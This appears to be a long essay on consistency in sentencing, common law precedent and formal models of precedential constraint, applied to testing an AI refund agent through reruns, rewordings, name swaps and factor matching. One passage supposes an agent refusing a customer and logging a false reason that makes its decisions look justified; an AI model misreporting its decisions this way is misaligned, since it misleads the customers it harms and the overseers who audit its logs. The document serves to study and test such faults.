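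Measuring disparity between judges could not have exposed this mistake. If all the judges in a courthouse apply the same ratio to a similar mix of cases, their average sentences rise by about the same amount and the gaps between them barely change. Anderson and colleagues state that the difference between crack and powder sentences is not disparity under their definition. Whether it is proportional depends on whether the form of the drug ought to matter.

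A harsh rule can improve measured consistency. Suppose one judge would give a street dealer two years and another would give him four. A five-year minimum removes the disparity by forcing both to impose a sentence that neither thinks he deserves. Something like this may have happened in the 1980s. In a study of three courts that Alschuler cites, Abigail Payne compared drug crimes, which had the new minimums, with property crimes, which did not. In two of the courts, disparity between judges did not fall for property crimes, so she credited the minimums with most of the overall improvement. Three courts is a small sample, but her result suggests that some of the apparent gain in consistency came from the same penalties that contained the crack ratio.

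People found the mistake by examining the reasons for the rule and its effects on different groups. In the fifteen-year review, Hofer and colleagues estimated that a 20-to-1 ratio would cut the gap between the average prison sentences of Black and white offenders by 9.2 months. They concluded that the existing ratio contributed more to that gap than any possible discrimination did. They wrote that any remaining unfairness in federal sentencing lay more in the rules than in judges' prejudices.

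### Twenty-four years to change the rule

In 1995 the Commission tried to treat crack and powder alike, but Congress and President Clinton rejected the amendment, the first time they had rejected any change to the guidelines. Congress did not act on the Commission's later proposals for a smaller change either. The Supreme Court provided some relief in 2007, when it allowed judges to reject the crack ratio in *Kimbrough*. Judges who then gave shorter sentences diverged from colleagues who kept to the ratio, so their corrections would have looked like a deterioration on a measure of disparity.

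The Fair Sentencing Act of 2010 lowered the ratio to about 18 to 1. But Congress did not make the change retroactive, so people sentenced under the old thresholds stayed in prison. Two people who had each sold ten grams of crack could now have very different prison terms because of their sentencing dates.

Congress did not extend the 2010 change to earlier sentences until the First Step Act, which President Trump signed on 21 December 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2019) describes the law as the result of several years of debate about how to reduce the federal prison population while protecting public safety. By August 2022, the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2022) had counted 4,226 sentence reductions under the crack provision, including at least 445 for people first sentenced before 2000. Commission figures from October 2020, when courts had granted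 3,363 reductions, show an average reduction of 71 months.

Retroactive relief of this kind is unusual. Reason's *Why prisoners continue to serve sentences that Congress has deemed unjust* (2026) points out that the First Step Act also shortened the penalties for repeat drug offenders, but only for people not yet sentenced. Some judges treated the resulting gap in sentences as an "extraordinary and compelling" reason to resentence a prisoner, but the Supreme Court ruled out that approach in *Rutherford v. United States* in May 2026.

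Letting judges revisit old sentences one by one would bring back some disparity, since some judges would be more willing than others to shorten them. Weiss (2026), in *Second Looks for Sentencing Equality*, argues that laws that allow this can still make sentences more equal by reducing disparities that prosecutors and legislatures created. That is plausible for a rule as far off as the crack ratio, where even an uneven correction would bring many sentences closer to what Congress now considers right.

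### How prosecutors gained power over sentences

Because prosecutors choose the charges and influence which facts reach the judge, the guidelines gave them great power over the sentence. Alschuler describes a 22-year-old with no criminal record whom police arrested twice with both drugs and a gun. The prosecutor could have chosen not to bring the gun charges, but after the man was convicted on them, Judge Myron Thompson had to impose a total of forty years, a sentence Thompson called "draconian".

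Prosecutors often do choose otherwise. In a random sample of cases from 2000, the Commission found that 20% of drug offenders who had used a gun received the separate mandatory sentence for it. Another 35% received the increase in the guidelines, and 49% received neither. (A few offenders received both, and the margin of error is about ten percentage points.)

The clearest evidence concerns earlier convictions. The law doubles the minimum sentence for a drug trafficker with a previous drug felony, but only if the prosecutor files a notice. Prosecutors can easily prove a criminal record, so weak evidence rarely explains a decision not to file. Yet fewer than 7% of the eligible offenders in the Commission's samples from 1995 and 2000 received the longer minimum.

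Plea bargains can hide prosecutors' choices from anyone who studies sentences. Suppose two dealers each sold 60 grams of crack under the old thresholds. One prosecutor proves the full amount, and the dealer gets at least ten years. The other offers a "fact bargain" in which both sides agree to 4 grams, and the dealer avoids the five-year minimum. If both judges accept these facts and follow the guidelines, the official data will show one 60-gram case and one 4-gram case, each with an appropriate sentence.

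When the Commission compared judges, it defined similar offenders by the charges of conviction and the facts established at the sentencing hearing. It acknowledged that treating people equally when they had actually done similar things was a more ambitious goal that also depended on uniform decisions before sentencing.

It is uncertain how often bargains of this kind evade the guidelines. Schulhofer and Ilene Nagel studied ten federal districts in the guidelines' early years and estimated that it happened in 20–35% of cases. The Commission estimated that in 14% of guilty pleas in 1989, the bargain led to a sentence below the original range, but it now considers both estimates unreliable. In a 1996 survey, about three quarters of trial judges said that prosecutors had more influence on the final sentence than judges did, and 73% called plea agreements a hidden source of unwarranted disparity.

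None of these figures shows that prosecutors treated similar offenders less consistently than before 1987, because nobody had comparable measurements from the earlier period. Judges in one early survey thought bargaining was about as common as before, although it had taken new forms. According to Alschuler, guilty pleas rose from 87% of federal convictions to 97%. That fits the idea that prosecutors gained bargaining power, but mandatory minimums would have had the same effect.

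The Commission's attempts to reconstruct what offenders really did can make undercharging look more or less common than it was. Probation officers may describe crimes that a prosecutor could not have proved at trial, which raises the estimate, while prosecutors sometimes withhold information from probation officers, which lowers it. Some evasions may also have been improvements, since Schulhofer and Nagel found that prosecutors and judges were often avoiding sentences they considered too harsh. There is good evidence that power moved to prosecutors and that they used it unevenly, but it does not show how much of the disparity removed from judges' decisions reappeared in prosecutors' decisions.

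Judges also decide some of the facts that researchers use to match cases. Alschuler was one of the lawyers for Michael Segal, an insurance broker convicted of fraud. The prosecution calculated a sentencing range of thirty years to life, and the defence calculated less than three years. One disputed question, which could change the sentence by 25 years, was whether state regulators had received an anonymous letter before Segal's company repaid the missing money. If another judge would have answered such a question differently, researchers who match cases on the answer will mistake the judges' disagreement for a difference between the offenders. Comparing judges' overall averages can reveal the problem, but only if some judges tend to rule against defendants more often than others.

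### What the shop's records would hide

The refund manager will face similar problems if she checks consistency using only the shop's records. Suppose the log lists the price, days late, reason code and decision for each late return. Omar's hospital stay and another customer's routine dental appointment both have the code "medical", and the agent refuses both requests. In the log, the two cases look alike and the decisions look consistent. She has to read some of the requests behind matching decisions, as well as those behind mismatches, to discover that the cases are different.

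Reading more requests may not expose a bad rule. If the shop's policy treats every opened box as used goods, every agent will refuse customers who opened the box only to look at the kettle, and their decisions will be consistent. The manager needs to ask what the rule is for and find out whether opened kettles really sell for less. If agent B then starts refunding these customers while agent A still refuses them, her check will find a new inconsistency even though the shop's decisions have improved. If the shop changes the rule for everyone, the new decisions will conflict with the old ones, and she will have to decide whether to refund the customers already turned away.

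The reason code may be wrong. An AI model that summarises each message for the deciding agent might leave out Omar's hospital stay. The agent could then treat every summary consistently and still refuse Omar for no good reason. If the agent fills in the code itself, it might refuse Omar and record that he forgot the deadline. He and Dana would then have different reasons in the log, which would seem to justify their different outcomes. To catch either mistake, the manager has to compare what Dana and Omar originally wrote.

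## When may a court depart from an earlier decision?

The refund manager compares decisions after the agent has made them. Courts in England, the United States and other common law countries try to keep their decisions consistent as they make them. A judge looks up how earlier courts resolved the same kind of dispute and often has to resolve it the same way. An earlier decision that a judge must follow is called a precedent. Large areas of English law, such as contract and trusts, rest mainly on precedents rather than statutes. Leggatt (2024), in *Precedent in English Law*, a lecture he gave while a justice of the UK Supreme Court, argued that without precedents each judge would do what he or she thought right, and nothing would promote consistency between judges.

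The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that individuals usually treat their own past decisions as guides to the right answer and think again if they doubt them. For example, a shopkeeper who decides that last week's refund was a mistake can refuse the next one. A common law court, however, generally has to follow a binding precedent even if it believes the earlier court got the law wrong. Whether courts ought to follow mistaken decisions is a separate question.

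### What a precedent contains

Many cases set no precedent, because the parties agree about the law and dispute only what happened. When the parties disagree about the law, the judgment typically has five parts: the facts, the legal issue, the court's reasoning, its ruling on the issue, and who won.

In the encyclopedia's example, a trustee holds a painting for another person's benefit. He gives it to a friend who doesn't know that the gift breaches the trust, and the beneficiary sues the friend to get it back.

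The issue is whether the friend must return the painting. In her favor, she acted in good faith, and the trustee had the legal power to transfer the painting, though not the right. If courts undo such transfers, people can be less sure that what they receive is theirs. But she paid nothing, and under a principle of property law, nobody can transfer a greater interest than they have. The court might decide for the beneficiary by ruling that anyone who (1) receives trust property (2) transferred in breach of trust (3) without paying for it must restore it.

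The ruling, which lawyers call the *ratio decidendi*, binds later courts, but other remarks in the judgment (*obiter dicta*) do not. If a later case meets all three conditions, the court must either follow the precedent, by ordering the recipient to return the property, or distinguish it. If the recipient paid, the precedent does not apply. The court may still use it as an analogy, which has less force than a binding precedent. Lamond (2006), in *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, notes that an earlier case has no weight as an analogy if the court finds its rationale unconvincing.

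It can be hard to tell exactly what a court ruled. In a famous case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail, and the court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. The ruling might cover beverages, anything people consume, or any article that could injure someone if its maker is careless. The court's reasoning usually supports one of these readings, but sometimes it leaves the question open. Even "has not paid" is unclear when a recipient has paid a token sum or half the market price.

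### Distinguishing and overruling

Now suppose a second trustee gives away a second painting. The recipient, again unaware of the breach, uses it as security for a loan before the beneficiary sues. All three conditions hold, so the precedent seems to decide the case. But the court may rule that a recipient who meets the three conditions can keep the painting if she has also (4) relied on the gift in such a way that returning it would leave her worse off. The beneficiary must then claim its value from the trustee.

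The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two formal limits on this move. The new ruling must keep all the conditions in the earlier ruling and add to them, and it must still support the earlier result. The ruling about the loan meets both limits, because the first recipient had not borrowed against her painting and would still have to return it. A ruling that recipients may keep the property if they acted in good faith would break the second limit, because the first recipient also acted in good faith and would have won.

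A court overrules a precedent by declaring it wrong, which ends its force, normally for past events as well as future ones. A higher court can overrule a lower one, but never the reverse. Appeal courts generally follow their own earlier decisions and can overrule them only in limited circumstances, such as when a decision was "plainly" wrong. Any court, however junior, may distinguish a precedent. For example, England's Court of Appeal could distinguish but not overrule decisions of the House of Lords, which was the highest court until the UK Supreme Court replaced it in 2009.

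The highest courts have not always claimed the power to overrule themselves. According to Leggatt, a chief justice in 1672 thought that a judge should not follow a judgment he believed mistaken, whichever court had given it. But by 1898 the House of Lords had confirmed that its own decisions bound it. Lord Halsbury reasoned that otherwise the parties could reargue every question and no appeal would ever be final. The House abandoned this rule in 1966. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024) note in *When Precedents Clash* that the House's successor usually sits in a larger panel when it overrules one of its own decisions. Bray (2025) observes in *The Concept of the Common Law* that the US Supreme Court has also changed its approach to precedent over the last century.

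A judge who cannot overrule a precedent has an incentive to distinguish it. Leggatt gives an extreme example from the late 1950s, when Lord Denning, sitting in the House of Lords, disagreed with an earlier decision of the House about a paint shop. Denning said it was decided on the facts of that shop and might be binding "if there is another such paint shop anywhere". Confining the ruling to paint shops meets both formal limits on distinguishing, because it keeps every earlier condition, adds one, and still supports the earlier result. If the law required nothing more, a judge could escape any precedent, since any two cases differ in some way.

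### Rule, principle or balance of reasons

Whether Denning went too far depends on what in a precedent binds later courts. Some theorists, including Joseph Raz, Larry Alexander and Frederick Schauer, hold that a precedent lays down a rule. On this view, the court in the first painting case created a rule about gifts of trust property, much as a legislature might, and later courts must apply it. This fits how lawyers separate the binding ruling from the other remarks in a judgment.

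Critics of the view that precedents lay down rules object that judges seldom write those rules in a fixed form. Leggatt's example is *Rylands v Fletcher*, in which water escaped from a reservoir and flooded a neighbour's mine. English lawyers speak of "the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*", but they have argued ever since about which activities and injuries it covers. The objection is not very strong, because lawyers also have to interpret statutes. Rules from precedents are often vaguer than rules from statutes, but they can still be rules.

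Leggatt also recalls the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's complaint that when judges make rules, they apply them to people who could not have known the rules in advance. Bentham compared this to training a dog by waiting until it does something and then beating it. Leggatt concedes that courts may follow a practice even if it is objectionable.

Distinguishing is harder for the rule account to explain. If a precedent lays down a binding rule, that rule should settle every case that meets its conditions, but the recipient who borrowed against her painting met all the conditions and won. Defenders of the account reply that every court has the power to narrow earlier rules within the two formal limits. It is then hard to explain why a junior court may amend a rule made by the country's highest court but may not overrule it. Lawyers also don't describe distinguishing as changing the law. They think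 the law already contained exceptions that the first court had no reason to mention.

Rule theorists have tried to make the power to narrow an earlier rule less peculiar. One proposal, close to a suggestion of Raz's, allows only the exceptions that the earlier court would have made had it faced the new facts. Schauer proposes a presumption against distinguishing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, real courts observe neither restriction. According to Stevens (2018) in *Reasoning by Precedent*, Alexander and his co-author Emily Sherwin go further, admitting that their version of the account leaves no room for distinguishing and would abolish the practice. They consider this a minor drawback because they think the rival accounts cannot show that precedents constrain judges at all.

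Other theorists, including Stephen Perry and Michael Moore, argue that the principles justifying a decision are what bind later courts. Suppose the first court's justification was that someone who returns a gift is no worse off than before she received it. That isn't true of a recipient who has borrowed against the gift, so the precedent doesn't govern her case. This helps explain why courts can distinguish cases. But courts also distinguish cases when a new consideration outweighs a justification that still applies. The account also blurs the line between precedent and analogy. If the justification were binding, it would bind courts in cases outside the ruling, where they are free to decide differently.

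Grant Lamond, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, regards a precedent as a decision on the balance of reasons in one case, which later courts must treat as correct. On his account, the ruling lists the facts that were decisive. Those facts outweighed the opposing considerations in that case, but they might not outweigh a new one. The court in the second painting case could therefore give weight to the loan, but it could not treat good faith as decisive, because the first court had already weighed it and found it insufficient.

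Lamond's account has to deal with a judge who thinks the precedent was wrong and might seize on any difference to avoid following it, for example that the first case concerned a painting and hers concerns land. Lamond answers that she may distinguish the precedent only if the difference provides a better argument against the earlier decision than the facts of that case already did. If land raises no special considerations here, she has to follow the precedent. By this test, Denning was wrong to distinguish the earlier case unless something about paint shops mattered to the legal question.

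Alexander doubts that judges can generally make such comparisons. McBride (2018) argues in *No Reasons* that Lamond misdescribes Raz's version of the rule account in important ways. Lamond's account is still a better description than the strict rule account of what courts do when they distinguish precedents. Its weakness is that a precedent constrains a judge only as far as she compares reasons honestly and well.

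### Four refund requests

Researchers in artificial intelligence and law have turned Lamond's idea into a formal model. They built on two earlier systems, HYPO and CATO, which represent a dispute as a list of factors, or features of the case that favor one outcome or the other. In a trade secret dispute, a factor for the plaintiff is that the defendant obtained the secret by deception, and a factor for the defendant is that the plaintiff had already disclosed it to outsiders. *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* (Horty and Bench-Capon, 2012) requires each new decision to be consistent with how earlier decisions balanced such factors.

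Suppose the shop's policy on faulty goods leaves room for judgment, and the manager lists four factors. The factors for a refund are that the customer reported a defect in time and has a receipt. The factors against are that the customer has opened the item and has already had a refund this year. The agent decides case A first.

| Case | For a refund | Against a refund | Decision | Consistent with case A? |
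|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Defect reported in time, receipt | Opened | Refund | |
| B | Defect reported in time, receipt | None | Deny | No |
| C | Defect reported in time, receipt | Opened, earlier refund this year | Deny | Yes |
| D | Defect reported in time | Opened | Deny | Depends on the reason given in case A |

The simplest test is the a fortiori constraint, under which a new case must get the same outcome as a precedent if it is at least as strong for that outcome. A new request is at least as strong for a refund as case A if it has every factor for a refund that case A had, and no factors against one that case A lacked. If *F* and *G* are the precedent's factors for and against its outcome, and *F′* and *G′* are the new case's factors for and against that outcome, the constraint applies when *F* ⊆ *F′* and *G′* ⊆ *G*.

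Case B has the same defect and receipt as case A, and the item is unopened. This makes case B stronger, so an agent that granted case A cannot consistently deny case B.

Case C adds an earlier refund, a factor against the customer that was absent from case A. Case C is therefore not at least as strong as case A, and the agent may deny it, just as the court in the second painting case could take account of the loan. But the agent has to base the denial on the earlier refund. If it denies case C only because the customer opened the item, the denial implies that an opened box outweighs a defect and a receipt together, which contradicts its decision in case A.

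Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, give the general definition behind these judgments. If a decider rules for one side on the basis of a reason *X*, the decision ranks *X*, and any larger reason that includes *X*, above all the opposing factors in that case and above any part of them. A set of decisions is inconsistent if it ranks one reason both above and below an opposing one.

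By this definition, the decision in case A means that a defect and a receipt outweigh an opened box. Denying case B implies that a defect and a receipt are insufficient even when no listed reason opposes them, so an opened box must outweigh them. The two decisions therefore rank the same reasons in opposite orders.

### How much does a stated reason settle?

Case D is the same as case A except that the customer has no receipt. Whether the agent may deny case D depends on which part of case A counts as the winning reason.

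In the result model, the winning reason consists of every factor on the winning side, so case A shows only that a defect and a receipt together outweigh an opened box. Case D has no receipt, which leaves the side that won case A with less support, and the agent may decide case D either way.

In the reason model, the winning reason consists of the factors the decider cited. Suppose the agent wrote in case A that it granted the refund because the customer reported a defect in time. By citing only the defect, it ranked the defect above the opened box, whether or not the customer has a receipt. Case D has the same defect and the same opened box, so the agent must grant the refund. If it had cited both the defect and the receipt in case A, case D would be open under both models.

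A short reason settles more cases than a long one, and sometimes too many. Each of the four factors can be present or absent, so there are 16 combinations. In the result model, case A settles 2 of them and case C settles another 4, for a total of 6. In the reason model, case A settles 4 if the agent cited only the defect. If the agent denied case C because of the earlier refund alone, that settles another 8, for a total of 12, because the agent must now refuse every customer with an earlier refund that year, even one who returns an unopened, defective kettle with a receipt. Settling more combinations makes later decisions easier to predict, but the agent may have committed the shop to refusals that nobody considered.

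The reason model is also stricter than the two formal limits on distinguishing, at least if those limits are read literally. A court could narrow the ruling in case A from "refund defects reported in time" to "refund defects reported in time if the customer has a receipt". This meets both limits, because the narrower ruling adds a condition to the old one and still supports the refund in case A. It would also let the agent deny case D, where the receipt is missing. Under the reason model, the agent could not deny case D on this ground, because the missing receipt is only the absence of a factor for a refund. If the manager adds "no receipt" to the factors against a refund, case D contains a new opposing factor and the agent may deny it.

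Liu and colleagues connect this model to computer programs that sort cases into categories. They proved that a set of precedents is consistent exactly when a single decision procedure could have produced all of them while respecting the a fortiori constraint for every combination of factors. A manager can therefore test the agent's log for consistency without knowing how the agent reasons. If the log passes, the manager can conclude only that some such procedure fits the decisions, since an agent that denies every request would also pass.

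### Who chooses the factors?

If the list of relevant differences is unrestricted, a decider can defend any set of decisions as consistent. Stevens illustrates this danger with a cruel parent who rewards one child for cleaning her room, punishes the other for doing the same, and claims to be consistent because one of the children has a missing tooth.

A list that is too short causes the opposite mistake. If the agent denied case B because the customer bought the item from another shop, and the list omits that factor, the manager will find an inconsistency where the agent had a good reason. Stevens notes that Horty and Bench-Capon set this problem aside, because their model starts only after someone has sorted the features of each case into factors for and against. Experiments would have to test whether a language model can do that sorting reliably.

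The outcome can also depend on how broadly the factors are described. Suppose the agent accepted a late return because the customer had been in hospital, and the next customer was late because of a death in the family. If the list of factors contains "in hospital", the second case lacks the factor that decided the first, and the agent is free to refuse. If the list contains "good reason for the delay", both cases have it, and the agent must grant the refund. Bench-Capon reports in *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint* that a case constrained at either level of description may be open at the other. He would let only the basic factors constrain the outcome and use the broader ones to explain it. As with the ginger beer problem, the choice of level settles some cases before anyone applies the model.

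Simple factors also ignore differences of degree. Suppose the agent gave Dana a refund when she returned her kettle on day 34 after a hospital stay. If lateness is a single factor, the agent must also refund anyone who returns a kettle on day 300 after a hospital stay. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021) describe how researchers came to accept that some aspects of a case can favour a side to different degrees. One remedy is to build degrees into the constraint, so that Dana's refund governs only returns that are no later than hers. The constraint then does not settle the case of a customer who returns a kettle on day 36 after a month in hospital, because her return is later than Dana's, though her excuse is better.

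The alternative is to deal with degrees beforehand. Bench-Capon and Atkinson, in *Dimensions and Precedential Constraint*, argue that degrees matter when someone decides which factors a case contains, and that the constraint itself can stay simple. The manager might list "up to a week late" and "more than a week late" as different factors. That is easier to apply, but the choice of cut-off then decides many refunds, because returns on days 37 and 38 count as different while returns on days 38 and 300 count as the same.

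### When precedents conflict

The original model assumes that past decisions are consistent with one another, but those in a real log may not be. Suppose the agent granted a refund in case A but denied one in case B, where the claim was stronger. If a new customer arrives with exactly the facts of case A, the agent must grant the refund to be consistent with case A and deny it to be consistent with case B.

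Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, construct the same problem from trade-secret cases and point out that comparing the facts cannot resolve it. Common law courts also consider which court made each decision and when. In general, the more recent decision of the higher court prevails. A decision no longer counts once a court with the power to overrule it has done so, and a lower court's decision never binds a higher court.

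In their earlier paper, Di Florio and colleagues also model *per incuriam* decisions, which a court made without knowing about a binding precedent. Later courts need not follow them. The researchers also do not treat two decisions from the same day or week as binding on each other, because neither court could have read the other's reasons in time. Copies of an agent that answer customers simultaneously cannot read each other's reasons in time either.

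The manager could use these principles to sort out her log. If she decided case A herself and the agent decided case B, her decision prevails. If the agent decided both but never looked up case A before denying case B, she can disregard case B. If it did look up case A and denied case B anyway, which decision stands depends on whether the shop allows the agent to overrule itself. If the shop does, case B replaces case A as the newer decision. But case B had both factors for a refund and neither factor against, so no request can be stronger on these factors, and the agent would have to deny every request that followed.

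## Which decisions of an AI agent count as like cases?

The formal model of precedent applies once someone has listed the factors in each case. The refund manager first has to decide which requests to compare. No other customer has sent exactly the request Omar sent about his kettle. She can send his request to the agent again, send a slightly altered version, or search the log for a similar one. Researchers have tried all three approaches, using five definitions of a like case, which the table lists from strictest to loosest.

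| Definition | A request that counts as like Omar's |
|---|---|
| Same case, run again | Omar's own request, sent to the agent a second time |
| Same case, reworded | Omar's request, rewritten politely or with typing errors |
| One irrelevant feature changed | Omar's request under another name |
| Same factors | Another customer's late return of an unused item after a hospital stay |
| Similar text | Any request whose wording resembles Omar's |

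If the agent answers two copies of the same request differently, the difference is hard to justify. But comparing copies reveals only one kind of fault. The looser definitions of like cases reveal more, and let the manager compare real customers with each other. They also produce more false alarms, in which the agent answered two requests differently because they differed in a way that matters.

### The same case, run again

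When the manager reruns Omar's request, any change in the answer comes from chance inside the system.

Developers often use language models as judges that pick the better of two answers, and they rank new models by the verdicts. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) tested whether four such judges repeat their verdicts. Ayyagari kept each judge on one version, turned off the deliberate randomness in its word choice (a "temperature" of zero), and ran every comparison ten times. On one widely used set of 500 prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%.

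The changes were concentrated in a few comparisons. Where Gemini ever changed its verdict, it did so about 40% of the time, which implies that its verdicts varied on roughly one comparison in eight and stayed the same on the rest. A refund agent with the same profile would treat most customers predictably but decide the close cases almost at random. The manager would not notice this in her weekly figures. Gemini's changes largely cancelled out in the totals, and no model's overall win or loss against the baseline changed in ten reruns.

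Rerunning one model also understates how much a verdict depends on the choice of model. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which one was expected to beat the other. Twelve of the expected results held in every rerun with Gemini as the judge, but only eight held for every judge that evaluated them.

Longer tasks leave more room for variation. National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) describes an experiment that ran each of several legal tasks 1,000 times on four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all now superseded. The models were 97–100% consistent on multiple-choice questions about the law. On a complex task that required applying legal principles to new facts, consistency fell to 17–61%. With fewer and shorter subtasks, it was 62–92%.

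These scores counted two answers as consistent only if both the reasoning and the conclusion agreed. That is too strict if the manager only cares who gets a refund. But the reasons matter if later decisions will follow them, because two runs that refund Omar for different reasons then commit the shop to different treatment of the next customer.

Rabanser and colleagues compared the steps an agent takes before it decides, as well as the final results. One measure, distributional trajectory consistency, compares how often each type of action occurs in each run. The other compares the order of the actions by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's sequence into the other's, then dividing by the length of the longer sequence.

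Suppose in one run the agent looks up Omar's order, reads the policy, checks for earlier refunds and pays. In another run it checks for earlier refunds before it reads the policy. Both runs contain the same actions, so they match perfectly on the first measure. Turning one sequence into the other takes two changes out of four steps, so the runs score 0.5 on the second. Rabanser and colleagues found that, across their models, agents chose similar actions from run to run but varied the order.

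A difference in the order of steps is often harmless, and flagging it is then a false alarm. But the order matters if the agent pays Omar before checking for earlier refunds. Both runs may end with the same outcome, but the run that paid first reached it by luck, which comparing outcomes would not reveal.

Some apparent changes come from the test itself. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, the judges gave their verdicts in free text, and about 24% of Gemini's could not be parsed. A poorly written program might count those as changed verdicts. In the full experiment, the judges had to enter their verdicts in a fixed field, and the manager can require the same of her agent.

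### The same case in other words

An agent can answer Omar's irritated paragraph the same way every time and still answer a calm version of it differently. To find this fault, the manager writes several versions of a request that mean the same thing. She is already making a judgment about relevance when she does this, because she assumes that tone should not affect a refund.

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents' sensitivity to wording by having a language model write five paraphrases of each task, then dividing each agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the originals. Sensitivity differed widely between models, and the newest ones were generally only a little less sensitive. The researchers also made the agents' tools fail and changed the format of the data the tools returned. Most models handled both changes well, so tool failures did less harm than paraphrasing.

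A ratio of accuracies can miss changes in individual decisions, however. If rewording turns ten right decisions wrong and ten wrong decisions right, accuracy stays the same, although twenty customers got a different answer. Comparing the decisions one by one is better, as *When Noise Fabricates Bias* does. Its judges read 3,822 short passages and decided whether each supported one person, another person or neither. A program then added typing errors or informal spellings, or removed punctuation, and the judges decided again.

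Typing errors at a level close to that of real text messages changed 1.2% of the verdicts from Google's Gemma model and 10.7% of those from Meta's older Llama model. Some of Llama's changed verdicts switched from one person to the other. Of the rest, 240 went from "neither" to one of the two people, and only two went the other way. For GPT-5.4, the figures were nearly even, at 30 and 24. At the refund desk, a one-sided effect would be worse than a random one. If typing errors pushed the agent towards refusal, customers who write in a second language would lose refunds more often than others, and correcting the average grant rate would not help them.

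Rewording causes false alarms when it changes the meaning. "I was in hospital when the deadline passed" is a better excuse than "I had a hospital appointment around then", but a model asked to paraphrase the first may produce the second. The noise experiment altered only spelling, punctuation and filler words, but nobody checked that every corrupted passage kept its meaning. The manager can have someone check that both versions of each case mean the same thing before the agent decides on them.

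She also has to separate the effect of the wording from chance. If the agent grants one version with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, one run of each will produce different decisions with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). If the agent grants Omar's request 80% of the time in either wording, the decisions will differ about a third of the time, just as they would between two runs of the same version. She should therefore run each version many times and compare the grant rates.

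### One feature changed

Discrimination is easier to detect if the test changes a fact about the person instead of the wording. The manager replaces Omar's name in his request with another name and changes nothing else. If the name should not affect the decision, the two requests are like cases.

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,100 Chinese criminal cases. Legal experts chose 65 features that should not affect sentencing, including the defendant's sex and wealth, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial online. The researchers rewrote the text in each file that mentioned a feature, which produced 177,100 versions, and asked 16 language models to pass sentence. They submitted each version as a separate query so that the models could not compare versions.

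Hu and colleagues separate inconsistency from bias. Their inconsistency score is the share of cases where changing a feature changes the model's output, in either direction. The score averaged more than 15% with the temperature at zero, though some of this is probably ordinary variation between runs. Bias is a shift in a particular direction, such as shorter sentences for women. They measured it by comparing versions of the same case and estimating how much each feature lengthened or shortened the sentence.

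With so many features, some will seem to matter by chance. At the loosest threshold Hu and colleagues used, one comparison in ten passes by chance, so about ten of their 96 would pass even if no feature had any effect. Fourteen of the 15 models tested at temperature zero had more significant results than chance would plausibly produce. When the defendant's sex or household registration made a difference, women generally received shorter sentences and defendants registered in rural areas tended to receive longer ones. Earlier research had found both patterns among human judges.

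More inconsistent models had fewer significant biases, and Hu and colleagues suggest that randomness may hide bias. Suppose the manager takes 100 requests and changes the customer's name in each. Eight customers lose their refund and two gain one. Rerunning the original requests might change just as many decisions, and even if the name had no effect, ten changes would split at least this unevenly about one time in nine. With 1,000 requests, a split of eighty to twenty would be strong evidence that the name matters. She needs to count the changes in each direction as well as the total, and she needs a larger test if the agent is noisier.

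This test gives a false alarm if the changed feature is relevant. Hu and colleagues therefore left out some crimes when testing certain features. For example, they left out bribery when testing the defendant's occupation, because a bribe-taker's job can matter in law. The level of the court, one of the features with the most widespread effects, is a harder case. It should not lengthen a sentence by itself, but higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so a reader could reasonably take it as a clue about the crime. Similarly, changing a customer's address might change the cost of collecting a kettle.

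Changing only one feature can also miss a bias. If the agent reacts to Omar's spelling or his neighbourhood, changing only his name leaves those clues in place.

Most of the models in the experiment were small or medium-sized and did not reason step by step before answering, so the percentages may not hold for current agents. But in this sample, newer models were not significantly less biased than older ones, and the one reasoning model was not clearly fairer than the rest.

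### Matching real customers by their factors

Suppose the agent always accepts a hospital stay as an excuse for returning a toaster late but never for returning a kettle late. It would pass every rerun and rewording. It would also pass the paired test unless the manager thought to change the product. She could find the fault by comparing Omar's case with that of a real customer who returned a toaster.

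To make that comparison, someone first marks the factors in each request. A short program can then apply the a fortiori constraint to every pair in the log and list the requests that were refused although they were at least as strong as one that was approved. The test can find unequal treatment that nobody suspected. It raises a false alarm if the list of factors is incomplete or someone marks a request wrongly.

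Small marking errors add up. If each request has four factors to mark and each mark is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, then all four marks are right for 81% of requests, and all eight are right for 66% of pairs. About a third of comparisons would therefore rest on at least one mistake, although not every mistake would change the result.

The manager would probably want a language model to do the marking. The best evidence on this comes from trade secret law, where researchers have long used CATO's catalogue of 26 factors. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) had one model write passages of two to four sentences, each illustrating a chosen factor. A second model labelled the passages, and a third settled disagreements. A person who checked 220 passages without seeing the labels agreed with the models on 217.

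Zhang and Ashley then ran the passages through three small models and trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. For every factor, the best classifier ranked a passage with the factor above a passage without it at least 99.8% of the time. But a classifier that only counted words and pairs of words did almost as well, so the passages were easy to classify, and the result doesn't show that the models represented anything beyond the wording. Omar's long paragraph, which mixes several factors, would be a harder test.

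*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models compare cases by giving them pairs of trade secret cases, each already reduced to four factors. One task was to list the distinctions, which are the differences that weaken the precedent. A distinction is either a factor that helped the winner of the precedent and is missing from the new case, or a factor against that side that appears only in the new case. Every model did this perfectly on all 253 pairs.

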